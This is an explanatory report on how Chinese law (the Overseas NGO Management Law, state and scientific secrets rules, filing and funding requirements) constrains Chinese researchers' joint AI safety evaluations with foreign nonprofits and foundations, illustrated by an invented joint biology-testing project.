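# How Chinese law and politics limit scientists' cooperation with foreign AI safety groups

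## How researchers test AI models together, and who oversees them in China

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is model testing, or evaluation, which measures what an AI model can do and how it behaves, especially whether it could help someone do serious damage, such as by explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. The United States and China lead the world in building AI models, and people far beyond each country's borders use its models, so testers in the two countries have reason to compare notes. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to trade best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

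Scientists who want to run tests together face different obstacles. A Chinese academic with an American partner may have to follow Chinese rules on foreign nonprofits, state secrets, data exports, technology exports, joint projects and travel, depending largely on what the partners share and whom each of them works for. Officials may also distrust the project because foreign money pays for it.

### What a joint round of testing produces

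*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such round step by step. The European Commission and government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. China took no part, although Mandarin was one of the test languages.

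For that strand, the participants adapted tasks from public datasets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing and impersonation. The participants translated the combined 158 tasks from English into eight languages and wrote simulated tools, so that an agent told to steal money could not take real money. Singapore then ran two models on the tasks and recorded the prompt, every use of a tool with the reasoning behind it, and the final answer. Two other models marked each record as a pass or a fail. Human annotators, who could see those verdicts, marked the same records. The group calculated a pass rate (the share of tasks that the humans marked as safe) and a discrepancy rate (the share on which the humans and a judging model disagreed).

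Even a modest round of testing like this uses or produces a lot of test materials: questions, scoring rules, raw model outputs, scores and methods. Partners in two countries would have to exchange these materials.

If each side does its part of a test and they publish only the total, some partners may be unable to check the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three joint exercises that this network of institutes has published. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record of Kenya running a model. A partner in that position contributes to the work but cannot repeat the test or check the result. According to the paper, independent testing takes computing power, access to the model, test data, scoring tools and steady funding, and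 a partner who lacks any of these depends on whoever holds it.

### What partners want from each other

Published papers are the easiest thing to share, but they often leave out details that another tester needs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts before drawing up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The standard includes the number and type of questions, how graders marked them, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and how human experts performed. Without these details, a score is hard to interpret. A model might score 40% because it knows very little, or because it knows a great deal but refused half the questions.

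Two teams that test the same model can benefit from comparing scores, because a disagreement points to a mistake in someone's set-up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used this check on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which means its developer published the trained parameters so that anyone can run and test it. CAISI ran the model on cloud computers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to rule out a fault in CAISI's configuration.

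The same evaluation helps to explain why testers value private questions. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished questions, it looked like a model from eight months earlier. Models may train on questions that are already on the web, so a correct answer may reflect memory instead of skill. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, which counts in its favour. However, DeepSeek may have reported the tests on which its model did well, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of leaked questions.

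In biology, a second reason to keep test questions private is that they can contain dangerous knowledge. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts biological tests into public tests, private tests of knowledge with both good and bad uses, and private tests of work directly related to harmful agents. The Virology Capabilities Test belongs to the middle group. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting and excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test belongs to the most sensitive group. Biosecurity experts chose its pathogens, which include influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses, for their potential use in weapons. Neither test measures whether someone could build a weapon with a model's help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the virology test measures relevant knowledge, not the whole course of misuse. Keeping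 the questions private also prevents outsiders from judging the tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a few sample questions would help them.

Raw outputs are the full text of a model's answers. A partner who has them can rescore them, spot refusals that a scoring program counted as ignorance, and find translation errors. They are also hard to share safely, because a correct answer about handling a dangerous pathogen is hazardous whether a person or a model wrote it. The proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that government institutes will want to share sets of dangerous responses and will need secure systems to do it.

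Testing methods may be the hardest thing to share. A test shows only what the testers managed to draw out of a model, so two laboratories need to know each other's prompting techniques to compare their scores. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify these techniques as sensitive because they can also improve a model's performance in use. The instruction to "think step by step" began as such a technique. A good test of a dangerous skill can also help someone trying to build a model with that skill measure their progress. For such reasons, they judge joint testing to be harder for rivals than joint work on verification or shared safety protocols, though they do not advise against it.

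Testers want access to models before release because a warning is most useful then, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, which nobody can recall. American and British government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. They have had less opportunity to test Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. The two institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of the way the model was hosted at the time.

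Finally, researchers can use informal briefings to share information nobody has written up, such as a test having proved useless or a company's plan to start training a large model next month. Chinese and Western scientists already meet in "Track II" dialogues, which are talks between people who do not represent their governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a statement on "red lines" for AI that came out of one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. A conversation leaves less of a record than a data file, but the rules on secrets also apply to speech.

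### The Chinese participants and who they answer to

Most of the Chinese academics with a public record on catastrophic AI risk work at public universities, above all Tsinghua University in Beijing. These universities are public institutions (*shiye danwei*), state-run bodies that are not government departments. The Ministry of Education directly oversees Tsinghua and several dozen other leading universities, while others answer to a provincial government or another ministry. Under the Higher Education Law, the president runs the university under the leadership of its Communist Party committee. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that presidents are generally Party officials themselves, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. A professor who wants a foreign partner is therefore under both administrative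 and Party authority, often exercised by the same people.

State-backed laboratories vary in how closely they are tied to the government. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do technical research with government support, while the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. All three have tested models for safety. Singer and colleagues report that some of this work covers catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would advise on making dangerous chemicals, although they found its quality sometimes unclear. All three also belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which does not itself test models. A laboratory with closer ties to a ministry can more easily get official backing for foreign contacts,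 but it probably has less freedom to arrange them on its own.

Private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI hold the models, and no single regulator oversees them. Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 essay, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, lists several, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body) and the science ministry. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a fuller version of the essay, adds that the government has sent officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the planning body to Chinese laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. It also reports that many of the most skilled experts work in private research institutes that have no power to demand access to a company's models. Private companies have Party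 organisations too, but their owners and managers run the business, so the Party has less direct control than in a university.

China has few independent AI safety organisations. Concordia AI in Beijing is the best known abroad. It has convened safety discussions in China, and one of its staff helped write the *International AI Safety Report*. A Chinese safety group can register as a nonprofit with the civil affairs authorities, who usually want a government department to sponsor it, or it can register as a company. Registering as a company is easier, but the group then has no sponsor to vouch for it when officials ask about its foreign contacts.

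### The foreign side

An American university can usually publish what it finds, but Bucknall and colleagues mention that its researchers have to check sanctions lists, the US Commerce Department's list of export-controlled items and whether a foreign partner may have military links. Foundations fund nonprofit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which specialise in testing, and people from both helped to write the STREAM standard. Adan and colleagues think a grant gives testers more independence than free credits from an AI company, because the company can withdraw its credits at will, while testers control a grant for as long as it runs.

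Government institutes affect joint testing even when they are not partners. CAISI has the task of assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and China is plainly among the adversaries. (Its name now refers to superintelligence, and its initials have become CAISSI. Lee and Hedlin put its budget at $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for the British institute.) A Chinese official who reads that mandate would naturally ask whether any American nonprofit's test results will end up at CAISI. This matters less for an open-weight model, since CAISI can download it and test it anyway.

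### The ranks of Chinese rules

The Legislation Law, which governs how China makes law, ranks published rules. The constitution comes first, followed by laws passed by the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee, such as the Law on Guarding State Secrets. Next come regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues, usually to fill in the details of laws. Order No. 841, on exit and entry, in force since 15 September 2026, has this rank.

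Ministries issue rules in their own fields. These rules must be based on a law or a State Council regulation, and without that basis they may not reduce people's rights or add to their duties. Ministries also publish catalogues, guidelines and notices, which rank below the rules. Researchers often have to consult them for details because Chinese laws tend to be short and broad.

Unpublished instructions are not part of this legal hierarchy. They may be internal ministry circulars, Party committee decisions or telephone calls. Nobody can lawfully be imprisoned for breaking one, but a university can withhold a signature, a budget or a promotion because of it. In principle, a lower rule that contradicts a higher one is invalid, but a lecturer who relied on this would have to challenge her own employer, probably without a copy of the instruction. Outsiders know about such instructions mostly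 from leaked texts, interviews and the accounts of people who encountered them. This evidence is weaker than a published text and goes out of date sooner.

### An invented joint project

The project and institutions in this example are invented. A laboratory at a Chinese public university and a US nonprofit agree to test a Chinese model for dangerous biological knowledge. The model is open-weight, so each side can run it on its own computers without asking the developer. The nonprofit brings 200 private questions in English about laboratory work with human pathogens. The Chinese laboratory translates them and writes 100 more in Chinese with the help of virologists on campus, since a model that refuses a question in one language may answer it in another. Both sides run all 300 questions, exchange the test materials, compare results and write a joint paper that leaves out anything hazardous.

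A US foundation pays for the computing, the virologists' time and the travel. Near the end of the ten-month project, a lecturer from the Chinese laboratory is to spend two weeks in California settling disagreements over the scoring. The lecturer has never done classified work.

Each of these steps runs into a different part of Chinese law or politics:

- The nonprofit and the foundation, which are both overseas NGOs in Chinese terms (nonprofit, nongovernmental bodies legally set up outside mainland China), begin a project with a mainland partner and pay for it.
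- The virologists write questions about pathogens, and the laboratory records what the model answers. Someone has to decide whether any of this is secret.
- The laboratory sends its questions, raw outputs and scores to the United States.
- It explains its prompting and scoring methods to the nonprofit.
- The university considers the joint project, the online meetings with the Americans and the visit.
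- The lecturer asks to travel and goes through border control.
- The foundation's money reaches the laboratory, and officials ask what the Americans want in return.

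## The Overseas NGO Management Law

The two American participants in the invented project, a nonprofit and a foundation, both need a lawful way to operate in mainland China before they sign an agreement or send money. The Overseas NGO Management Law sets out their options. Its full title is the Law on Administration of Activities of Overseas Nongovernmental Organizations in the Mainland of China. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed it in April 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. Most of its articles concern who may run a project, who may pay for it and which police office must be informed, and few concern the information that partners share with each other.

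ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, publishes the law's text in Chinese and English. The Standing Committee amended the law in November 2017, according to *中華人民共和国海外非政府組織国内活動管理法(仮訳)* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. The same decision amended the Accounting Law, so the change probably concerned accountants and did not affect the rules on partners and filings.

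### Who and what the law covers

Article 2 gives foundations, social groups and think tanks as examples of overseas NGOs. Hong Kong counts as outside the mainland, so an American nonprofit can't avoid the law by working through a Hong Kong affiliate. Hong Kong groups start about half of all temporary activities, according to ChinaFile's *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022).

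The definition excludes companies, because they exist to make a profit, and government bodies such as CAISI. Universities are harder to classify. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, thinks a foreign university could fit the definition, although some might avoid it by arguing that they are governmental or for-profit. An American state university could argue that it is governmental, but a private nonprofit one would have to rely on Article 53, which leaves some academic exchanges to other rules.

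The law applies only to activities in mainland China. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that an American nonprofit needs no permission under this law to download a Chinese open-weight model and test it in California, and that a professor in Beijing may read the results and send comments.

Article 3 lists the fields in which overseas NGOs may work, including science and technology, which clearly covers model testing. Article 5 bars them from carrying out or funding profit-making or political activities in the mainland, endangering national security, or harming China's national interests. The law does not define "political activity", and Franceschini and Nesossi's *The Foreign NGOs Management Law* points out that much of the work the law permits is political at some level. A paper that only reports a model's score on a biology test looks technical. If it also recommended that Beijing delay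 the release of powerful models, an officer could more easily call the project political, though this is a guess about how someone might read an undefined term.

Under Article 6, the police register overseas NGOs, through the Ministry of Public Security and its provincial bureaus, whereas the Ministry of Civil Affairs registers Chinese ones. The Chinese government has said it chose the police because they know most about handling matters that involve foreigners, and it also acknowledges security concerns about foreign groups, according to *China Builds New Framework Governing Civil Society Organizations, Part II* (2016), by lawyers at Covington & Burling in The National Law Review.

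### Opening a representative office

Under Article 9, an overseas NGO can either register a representative office or file a temporary activity. If it does neither, it may not work in the mainland or pay anyone else to work there on its behalf.

A representative office suits long-term work. The NGO must have existed for at least two years and done real work abroad in that time, which excludes the newest AI safety groups. It must also persuade a supervisory unit, usually a government department, to sponsor it. Once the unit agrees, the NGO has 30 days to apply to the police, who have 60 days to decide. Each December, the office sends its supervisory unit a plan for the coming year. It must submit an audited report on the past year to the unit by the end of January and to the police by the end of March, and it must publish the report.

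Finding a supervisory unit is the hard part. The police publish directories of eligible bodies, and the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau issued a new one for the city in October 2024. Some bodies on the national list, such as the China Association for Science and Technology, look like natural sponsors for a technical group. However, Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) explains that the law is vague about what supervisory units must do and by when, and that these units worry about liability for a foreign group's activities. An official who sponsored an American AI safety nonprofit would probably gain little from successful work but share the blame if it went badly. A group that cannot find a sponsor has no remedy under the law.

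The law firm Morgan Lewis counts 728 representative offices of overseas NGOs in March 2026. Of these, 62 opened in 2025, the most in five years. The numbers are small for a country of China's size, and most of the new offices may have little in common with a group that tests AI models, since trade and industry associations accounted for nearly 80 percent of the offices registered in 2021, according to ChinaFile. The Sinica Podcast (2025) gives a higher count, 779 registrations by January 2025. The two figures are compatible if the higher one includes offices that later closed, though neither source says so.

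Shanghai, home to 15 of the 62 new offices, has made the process easier for technology groups. Since January 2025, the Pudong district has offered to help overseas NGOs find a supervisory unit. It also lets economic and technology groups charge reasonable fees for nonprofit activities once they have filed the necessary papers. Since January 2026, authorities in the Lin-gang Special Area, within Pudong, have been able to act as the supervisory unit for technology groups and most economic ones. Lin-gang also reimburses half of some costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events. Groups still setting up an office can claim for their temporary activities too. Lin-gang also helps researchers access the international internet, which would be useful to anyone who tests foreign models.

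An AI safety nonprofit might qualify as a technology group under the Lin-gang scheme. If officials there thought its real work was policy or security, they could only help it approach another department. Morgan Lewis describes the scheme's terms but not who has used it, so it is too early to tell how generously officials apply it.

### Filing a temporary activity

Most joint tests last months, so a temporary activity suits them better than a representative office. For this, the NGO doesn't need a supervisory unit, but it needs a Chinese partner, which must do nearly all of the paperwork.

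It isn't always clear whether a project counts as an activity under the law. ChinaFile's *Temporary Activity FAQs* reports that officials who know how the police apply the law have mentioned three considerations: whether the NGO pays, whether it will publicise the event or its results, and whether foreign participants act in the NGO's name or their own. A project can count even without foreign money. ASAE's *China's Overseas NGO Law*, a guide for American associations, suggests that sending a speaker to a private technical workshop would probably need no filing, while co-sponsoring a 300-person conference in Beijing likely would. A joint test that leads to a paper under the nonprofit's name is closer to the conference, while a video call in which two scientists discuss their work is closer to the workshop, at least if they speak for themselves.

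Under Article 16, the partner must be a state organ, a people's organisation (an official mass body such as the All-China Women's Federation), a public institution or a registered social organisation. According to ChinaFile, a Beijing police official told a meeting of foreign NGOs in November 2018 that companies and individuals do not qualify. This excludes the companies that build Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and any Chinese safety group registered as a company, but not public universities.

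The partners then assemble the documents that Article 17 requires. The NGO proves that it legally exists, and the two sides sign a written agreement. China Development Brief's *Practical Guide to the ONGO Law (Registration and Filing)*, written by Beijing Normal University researchers in 2017 and not legally binding, advises them to state the activity's name, type, location, dates, funds and content. A notary and a Chinese consulate must authenticate the proof of existence, and a qualified agency must translate foreign-language documents. Each funder explains where its money comes from, even if the agreement already covers this. One NGO told ChinaFile that preparing the documents took several weeks and cost more than $1,000. A large foundation can manage that, but it is a burden on a small group that wants to run a two-day workshop.

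The Chinese partner also needs approval from the body that oversees it. Some universities, including Tsinghua and Peking, may approve their own cooperation with overseas NGOs, according to the guide.

At least 15 days before work starts, the partner files the papers with the provincial-level police where it is based. Beijing police have refused many late filings, and the official at the 2018 meeting said the police had no power to shorten the period. Apart from this deadline, the law treats the filing as a notification, not an application for permission. An earlier draft required a permit, but legislators dropped this requirement after hearing that overseas NGOs ran so many temporary activities that permits would disrupt normal exchange, according to the drafting reports published with the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *关于《中华人民共和国境外非政府组织管理法（草案）》的说明* (2016).

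The difference between a filing and a permit is smaller in practice than in law. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *FAQ* notes that the police must confirm they have received all the documents from the NGO, so they can delay a project by asking for more. The police must also tell the partner to stop if they think the activity violates Article 5. Still, ChinaFile knew of no filing that the police had openly rejected because of its content. Projects tended to fail earlier, when the NGO couldn't find a willing partner or the partner's superiors wouldn't sign.

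A temporary activity may last up to one year. ChinaFile's English translation ties this limit to emergency relief, but the Chinese text applies it to all temporary activities. A longer project needs a new filing each year, even if the partners have signed a multi-year agreement. Within 30 days after an activity ends, both partners must report in writing to the police on what they did and how they spent the money.

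Overseas NGOs run temporary activities in China far more often than they open offices. The Sinica Podcast counts more than 6,600 filings for such activities by January 2025. According to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, about a third of the activities in the first eleven months of 2017 lasted less than a month and another third lasted eleven or twelve months, so a ten-month research project would not look unusual. It is unclear whether any of the filings concerned AI safety. ChinaFile sorted them by field, but its nearest category was "technology", and it stopped updating its records in 2022. The police publish each filing online, so a project called "testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge" would attract attention, and the partners might prefer a duller but accurate title.

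### Grants, bank accounts and penalties

Article 22 requires foreign money for a temporary activity to go through the Chinese partner's bank account. The partner must keep separate accounts for it and spend it only on the project. No one may receive or pay out project money in the mainland by any other route. This ban originally covered only the overseas NGO, but the final text added Chinese partners and individuals because some members of the Standing Committee feared a loophole. An American foundation therefore can't wire a stipend directly to a graduate student in Beijing.

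Article 32 bars any organisation or person in the mainland from accepting a commission or funding from an overseas NGO that has neither registered an office nor filed its activity. A commission need not involve a grant. If an American NGO that had done neither asked a Chinese virologist to write evaluation questions, she could break the rule by agreeing, even if she worked unpaid.

An overseas NGO that only provides money also needs a filing. China Development Brief gives the example of one overseas NGO working with a Chinese partner while another donates the money, and says the Chinese partner must file on the donor's behalf as well. NGOs in China (2016), a blog that followed the law closely, likewise expected that both one-off and continuing funding would most likely count as temporary activities.

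The police can issue a warning, suspend the activity and confiscate illegal gains for improper accounts, departures from the filed plan or failure to report. In serious cases they can ban the activity (Article 45). The penalties are heavier for working without a registration or filing. The police can stop the work, seize the money and warn the people directly responsible, or detain them for up to ten days if the case is serious (Article 46). The same penalties apply to Chinese people and organisations who knowingly cooperate with an unfiled NGO or take its money. The word "knowingly" should protect a junior researcher who believed that her university had filed, but it would do little to protect the university, which was responsible for filing.

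Article 47 covers overseas NGOs that illegally obtain state secrets, fund political activities or spread harmful information that endangers national security. Those directly responsible face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if their conduct is a crime. An NGO that loses its registration or has its activity banned may not return for five years. The ministry can also put an NGO that violated Article 47 on a list of groups that may not return at all.

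If the police suspect a violation, they can enter premises, question people, copy documents and, with a court's approval, freeze bank accounts. The drafters added the requirement of suspicion at the last reading to prevent arbitrary inspections. The power to copy documents matters most for a testing project, because an inspection could expose private test questions that the Chinese laboratory holds. It is unclear whether this has ever happened to a scientific project, or how often the police impose any of the penalties.

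### What Article 53 exempts

Foreign universities worried about early drafts of the law, which would have brought ordinary academic exchange under police supervision. Under Article 53, "relevant state regulations" apply instead of the law when foreign schools, hospitals, or research institutions and academic organisations in natural science and engineering work with their Chinese counterparts. According to the drafting reports, normal academic exchange between such institutions could stay outside the law. Hao Yunhong of the Ministry of Public Security's NGO office then told European businesses that the law would not affect foreign universities, according to The PIE News' *Foreign HEIs exempt from China's NGO law*. Exempt exchanges therefore need no filing, but Article 5 still applies, so foreign universities, like foundations, may not fund political activity in China.

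The police have read the exemption narrowly. According to NGOs in China, the ministry said at a question-and-answer session in 2016 that the exemption covered two institutions of the same type, such as a foreign school and a Chinese school, and that it might decide other pairings case by case. This leaves uncertain whether the exemption covers a foreign medical school working with a Chinese hospital, a case that Hogan Lovells' *China's New Law on Foreign NGOs* (2016) had raised.

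An American university that works with a Chinese public university has the strongest claim to the exemption, because both are schools and so fit Hao's statement. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a research institute, so a university that tests models with it might need a decision from the police. Chinese AI companies aren't on the list in Article 53 and can't act as the partner for a temporary activity either. If the university counts as an overseas NGO, the text seems to leave neither the exemption nor the filing route open to a joint test with DeepSeek in China. The parties might find another legal form, such as a commercial contract with a separate company.

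A nonprofit evaluator such as METR or SecureBio could describe itself as an engineering or natural science research institution. The law doesn't define the term, and the description is reasonable for a group that runs experiments and publishes the results. But a Chinese university would still be a different type of institution, so a Chinese research institute would be a better partner. Even then, filing would be safer. An evaluator that didn't file would be relying on a local officer to agree that it didn't have to, and its Chinese partner would share the penalty if the officer disagreed.

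Think tanks have a weaker claim to exemption under Article 53. Article 2 names them as overseas NGOs, and a policy institute doesn't do natural science or engineering. In the Chinese text of Article 53, "natural science and engineering" comes before both "research institutions" and "academic organisations" and most naturally qualifies both. Some English versions seem to exempt "academic organisations" in any subject, which would help a centre for AI governance, but the Chinese wording doesn't readily support that reading. A think tank that wants to hold a workshop in Beijing on rules for AI should therefore plan to file and expect more questions about Article 5 than a technical group would face.

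Foundations have no argument for exemption, because Article 2 names them as overseas NGOs and Article 53 does not list them among the exempt organizations. The law is less clear when a foundation gives a grant to an American university, which then spends some of it on work with a Chinese university. This looks exempt because the cooperation is between two schools. However, Article 9 bans funding work in China "covertly", and an officer might apply this to a foundation that chose the Chinese recipient and used the American university to deliver the money. The risk seems lower if the American university designed the project and each university pays its own costs.

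The law may also be applied more strictly than its text requires. In the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Securitizing Overseas Nonprofit Work in China*, the legal scholar Mark Sidel writes that in 2018 and 2019 the ministry held intensive meetings and trainings across China to bring universities and research institutions into the law's framework. Even if Article 53 covers an American professor's project, her Chinese colleague's university may still want a filing.

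### Paying for a trip abroad

Article 9 bans an unregistered overseas NGO from funding people in mainland China to carry out activities in the mainland. On this reading, an American nonprofit could pay for a Chinese scientist to attend a meeting in London without a filing. The law's drafting reports partly support this reading. They place Chinese scholars who hold posts in overseas scientific and academic organisations, or take part in their activities, outside the law, but they don't mention who pays for the trip.

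The opposing argument is about funding. ChinaFile's *Can a foreign NGO without a representative office give money to individuals* concludes from Article 22 that foreign NGOs apparently can't give grants directly to individuals, even for travel to workshops abroad, unless a Chinese partner handles the money. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law also thinks funding such a trip could count as a temporary activity. The Chinese wording of Article 32 gives this view some support. The ban on accepting money comes before the words "in the mainland" in the sentence, so a strict reader could apply that phrase only to people who act as the NGO's agents.

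The better view seems to be that the trip itself is not a mainland activity, since the whole law concerns activities in the mainland. But the way the trip is paid for could still cause trouble. If the nonprofit buys the ticket and pays the hotel from its own account abroad, no project money is paid out in China. A transfer to the scientist's personal account in Beijing is much riskier. If the trip is part of a project that the Chinese partner has already filed, the simplest solution is to include the travel in that project's budget.

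### The invented project's contract and grant

The American nonprofit can't safely rely on Article 53 because, unlike its partner, it isn't a school. The foundation can't rely on the article at all. The Chinese university is an eligible partner for a temporary activity, so it should file one. The agreement should be with the university, which has the official seal and the bank account, and should describe the laboratory's work in enough detail to match the filing.

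If the work starts on 1 March, the university must file by 14 February. It would be sensible to start the paperwork in December because authentication and translation take so long. The partners should file for a full year instead of the planned ten months, because checking disputed scores and revising the joint paper could easily take them into the following January or February. Article 46 penalises those who continue an activity after its period has ended.

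The filing has to account for both American bodies. China Development Brief's guide says that the partners should file by project, with the largest funder explaining how the others contribute, and that a donor needs the Chinese partner to file on its behalf. The guide doesn't say whether one filing can meet both requirements, so the university should ask its local police before the foundation sends anything.

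The foundation's money then goes into the university's account. The university pays the virologists for writing questions, and the nonprofit must not pay them directly. The treatment of computing is less clear. If the nonprofit rents servers in the United States and gives the laboratory a login, no money enters China, but the access is still a form of support, so the partners should list it in the agreement.

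Article 20 forbids overseas NGOs from imposing conditions on Chinese partners that violate Chinese law. An American grant agreement might require the recipient to share all data and allow an audit of its records. Here, the contract should require the laboratory to share questions and raw outputs only where Chinese law permits it, and the nonprofit should plan for the possibility that it won't receive some of them. The parties should also agree that the project's paper will report results and leave policy recommendations to each side's separate work, in case someone asks whether the foundation is funding political activity.

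The police filing covers the cooperation and the money. It does not give the laboratory permission to export its test materials or explain its methods. If a virologist's questions turned out to contain a state secret, a correct filing would not protect her or the nonprofit.

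## State secrets, work secrets and espionage law

Under Article 2 of the Law on Guarding State Secrets, a state secret is a matter that relates to national security and interests, that officials have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Sensitivity alone doesn't make a subject secret. A virologist can write test questions about dangerous pathogens without breaking this law, as long as she doesn't draw on anything classified, though she may find it hard to learn what is classified. Work secrets, and documents or data "related to national security" under the Counter-Espionage Law, are looser categories that also cover unclassified information.

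The National People's Congress Standing Committee revised the state secrets law in February 2024, effective 1 May, and a JETRO translation updated in March 2026 lists no later amendment. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the earlier law's broad definition of state secrets. Some English translations make the definition look narrower. LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), for example, uses the phrase "a vital bearing on national security and interests", but the Chinese verb, *guanxi*, only means "relate to".

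### Who classifies information

Article 13 lists the fields in which secrets can arise, including defence, foreign affairs, the economy, and science and technology. The national secrecy administration can add others. A matter in one of these fields qualifies as a secret if a leak could harm the country's security or interests.

Only some bodies may classify new information. Central and provincial bodies can classify it as top secret, highly secret or secret. Prefecture-level bodies, which usually govern a large city and the counties around it, can use only the lower two levels. These bodies may delegate their authority to an institution that often produces secrets, such as a university with defence research. The 2025 classification rules define "often" as an average of at least six new secrets a year over the past three years. An institution without this authority must protect potentially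 secret material and immediately ask the body above it to decide whether to classify it.

Inside an institution, the employee who handles the material proposes its secrecy level, how long it should stay secret and who may know about it. The head of the institution, or someone the head has appointed, then approves the proposal. Both must follow official lists that set the level and duration for each kind of secret. The secrecy administration draws up these lists, alone or with the ministry concerned, and shares them only with the people it considers relevant. The lists may themselves be secret. An American partner will almost certainly never see one, and a Chinese AI researcher may have to rely on her university's secrecy office to read it for her.

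Anyone who summarises, edits or adds detail to an existing secret must give the new document the same secrecy level, and needs no special authority to do so. If a virologist based a test question on a classified report, the question would have the same level as the report.

Some material seems to meet the law's definition of a state secret but appears on no list. In that case, Article 25 of the State Council's implementing regulations, in force since September 2024, requires the institution to choose a provisional secrecy level, protect the material and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration, which for most universities means the provincial office, then has another ten working days to decide.

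### Scientific secrets and foreign partners

The science ministry and the secrecy administration issued rules on scientific secrets in 2015. Article 9 covers any scientific matter whose disclosure could weaken defence or public security, reduce China's competitiveness in science and technology, hold back long-term development, or damage the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations. The references to competitiveness and reputation create a legal risk for model testing. A report that a leading Chinese model explains how to grow a virus could damage the reputation of Chinese AI, and an official could stretch that into damage to the country's reputation.

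Article 11 excludes information that is already public in China or abroad, and information whose spread would be hard to control. It also excludes technology that is neither internationally competitive nor relevant to defence or public security. The 2025 classification rules contain similar exclusions for all state secrets, and bar officials from classifying trade secrets, private personal information and work secrets as state secrets. A published paper or a public set of test questions is therefore safe to share under this law.

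The higher the level of a scientific secret, the higher the approval it needs before it can go to a foreign party:

| Level | Harm a leak could cause | Usual time limit | Who can approve giving a scientific secret to a foreign party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Especially serious | 30 years | The science ministry, with the consent of the central department responsible; in principle, nobody should share it |
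| Highly secret | Serious | 20 years | The central department responsible |
| Secret | Some | 10 years | The central or provincial department responsible |

The foreign party must also sign a confidentiality agreement, and under the 2024 regulations the Chinese institution must first assess the request. These approvals would rarely help a joint test, because Article 30 of the 2015 rules bars secrets from open joint research, lectures and published papers. A foreign nonprofit that accepted a Chinese secret would also have to keep it from its colleagues and funders.

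Partners can reduce the risk of surprises by asking about secrecy before work starts. The 2015 rules tell institutions to consider classification when they approve a project, and Tsinghua's rules on graduate theses (2021) require a classification decision on any thesis involving secrets before the student formally begins the research. The supervisor proposes a level and the department's classification officer decides. However, the 2015 rules call for further checks when experts evaluate the results and when the project ends, so a project that isn't classified at the start could be classified later.

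### Review before a paper or talk, and staff who hold secrets

A 2010 education ministry order requires Chinese universities to review information for secrecy before they release it. The 2024 regulations set the same rule for all institutions that handle secrets and require them to check each item. If an institution publishes a secret without proper review, its managers can face discipline or prosecution.

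These provisions concern publication, but a joint test depends mainly on private exchanges. Emailing a spreadsheet of raw outputs to a colleague in California is not publication, so the formal review might not apply. The ban on secrets in private communications still applies, and it makes the sender responsible for judging what is secret. A careful laboratory would ask for a review even where the rules don't clearly require one. Some universities require more than the national rules. At Northwest A&F University, a secrecy committee under the university's Party committee approves foreign exchanges as well as publicity.

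The law sorts staff whose posts give them access to secrets into core, important and ordinary grades. Their employers vet and train them, and they sign a secrecy pledge. Under the 2015 rules, they must tell their institution before they join any scientific exchange with foreigners, and go through secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or speak at an academic meeting. Southwest Jiaotong University has posted an undated rule that applies this to conferences, document exchanges and joint research, both in China and abroad. Before a trip, staff read a code of conduct, sign another pledge and fill in a registration form.

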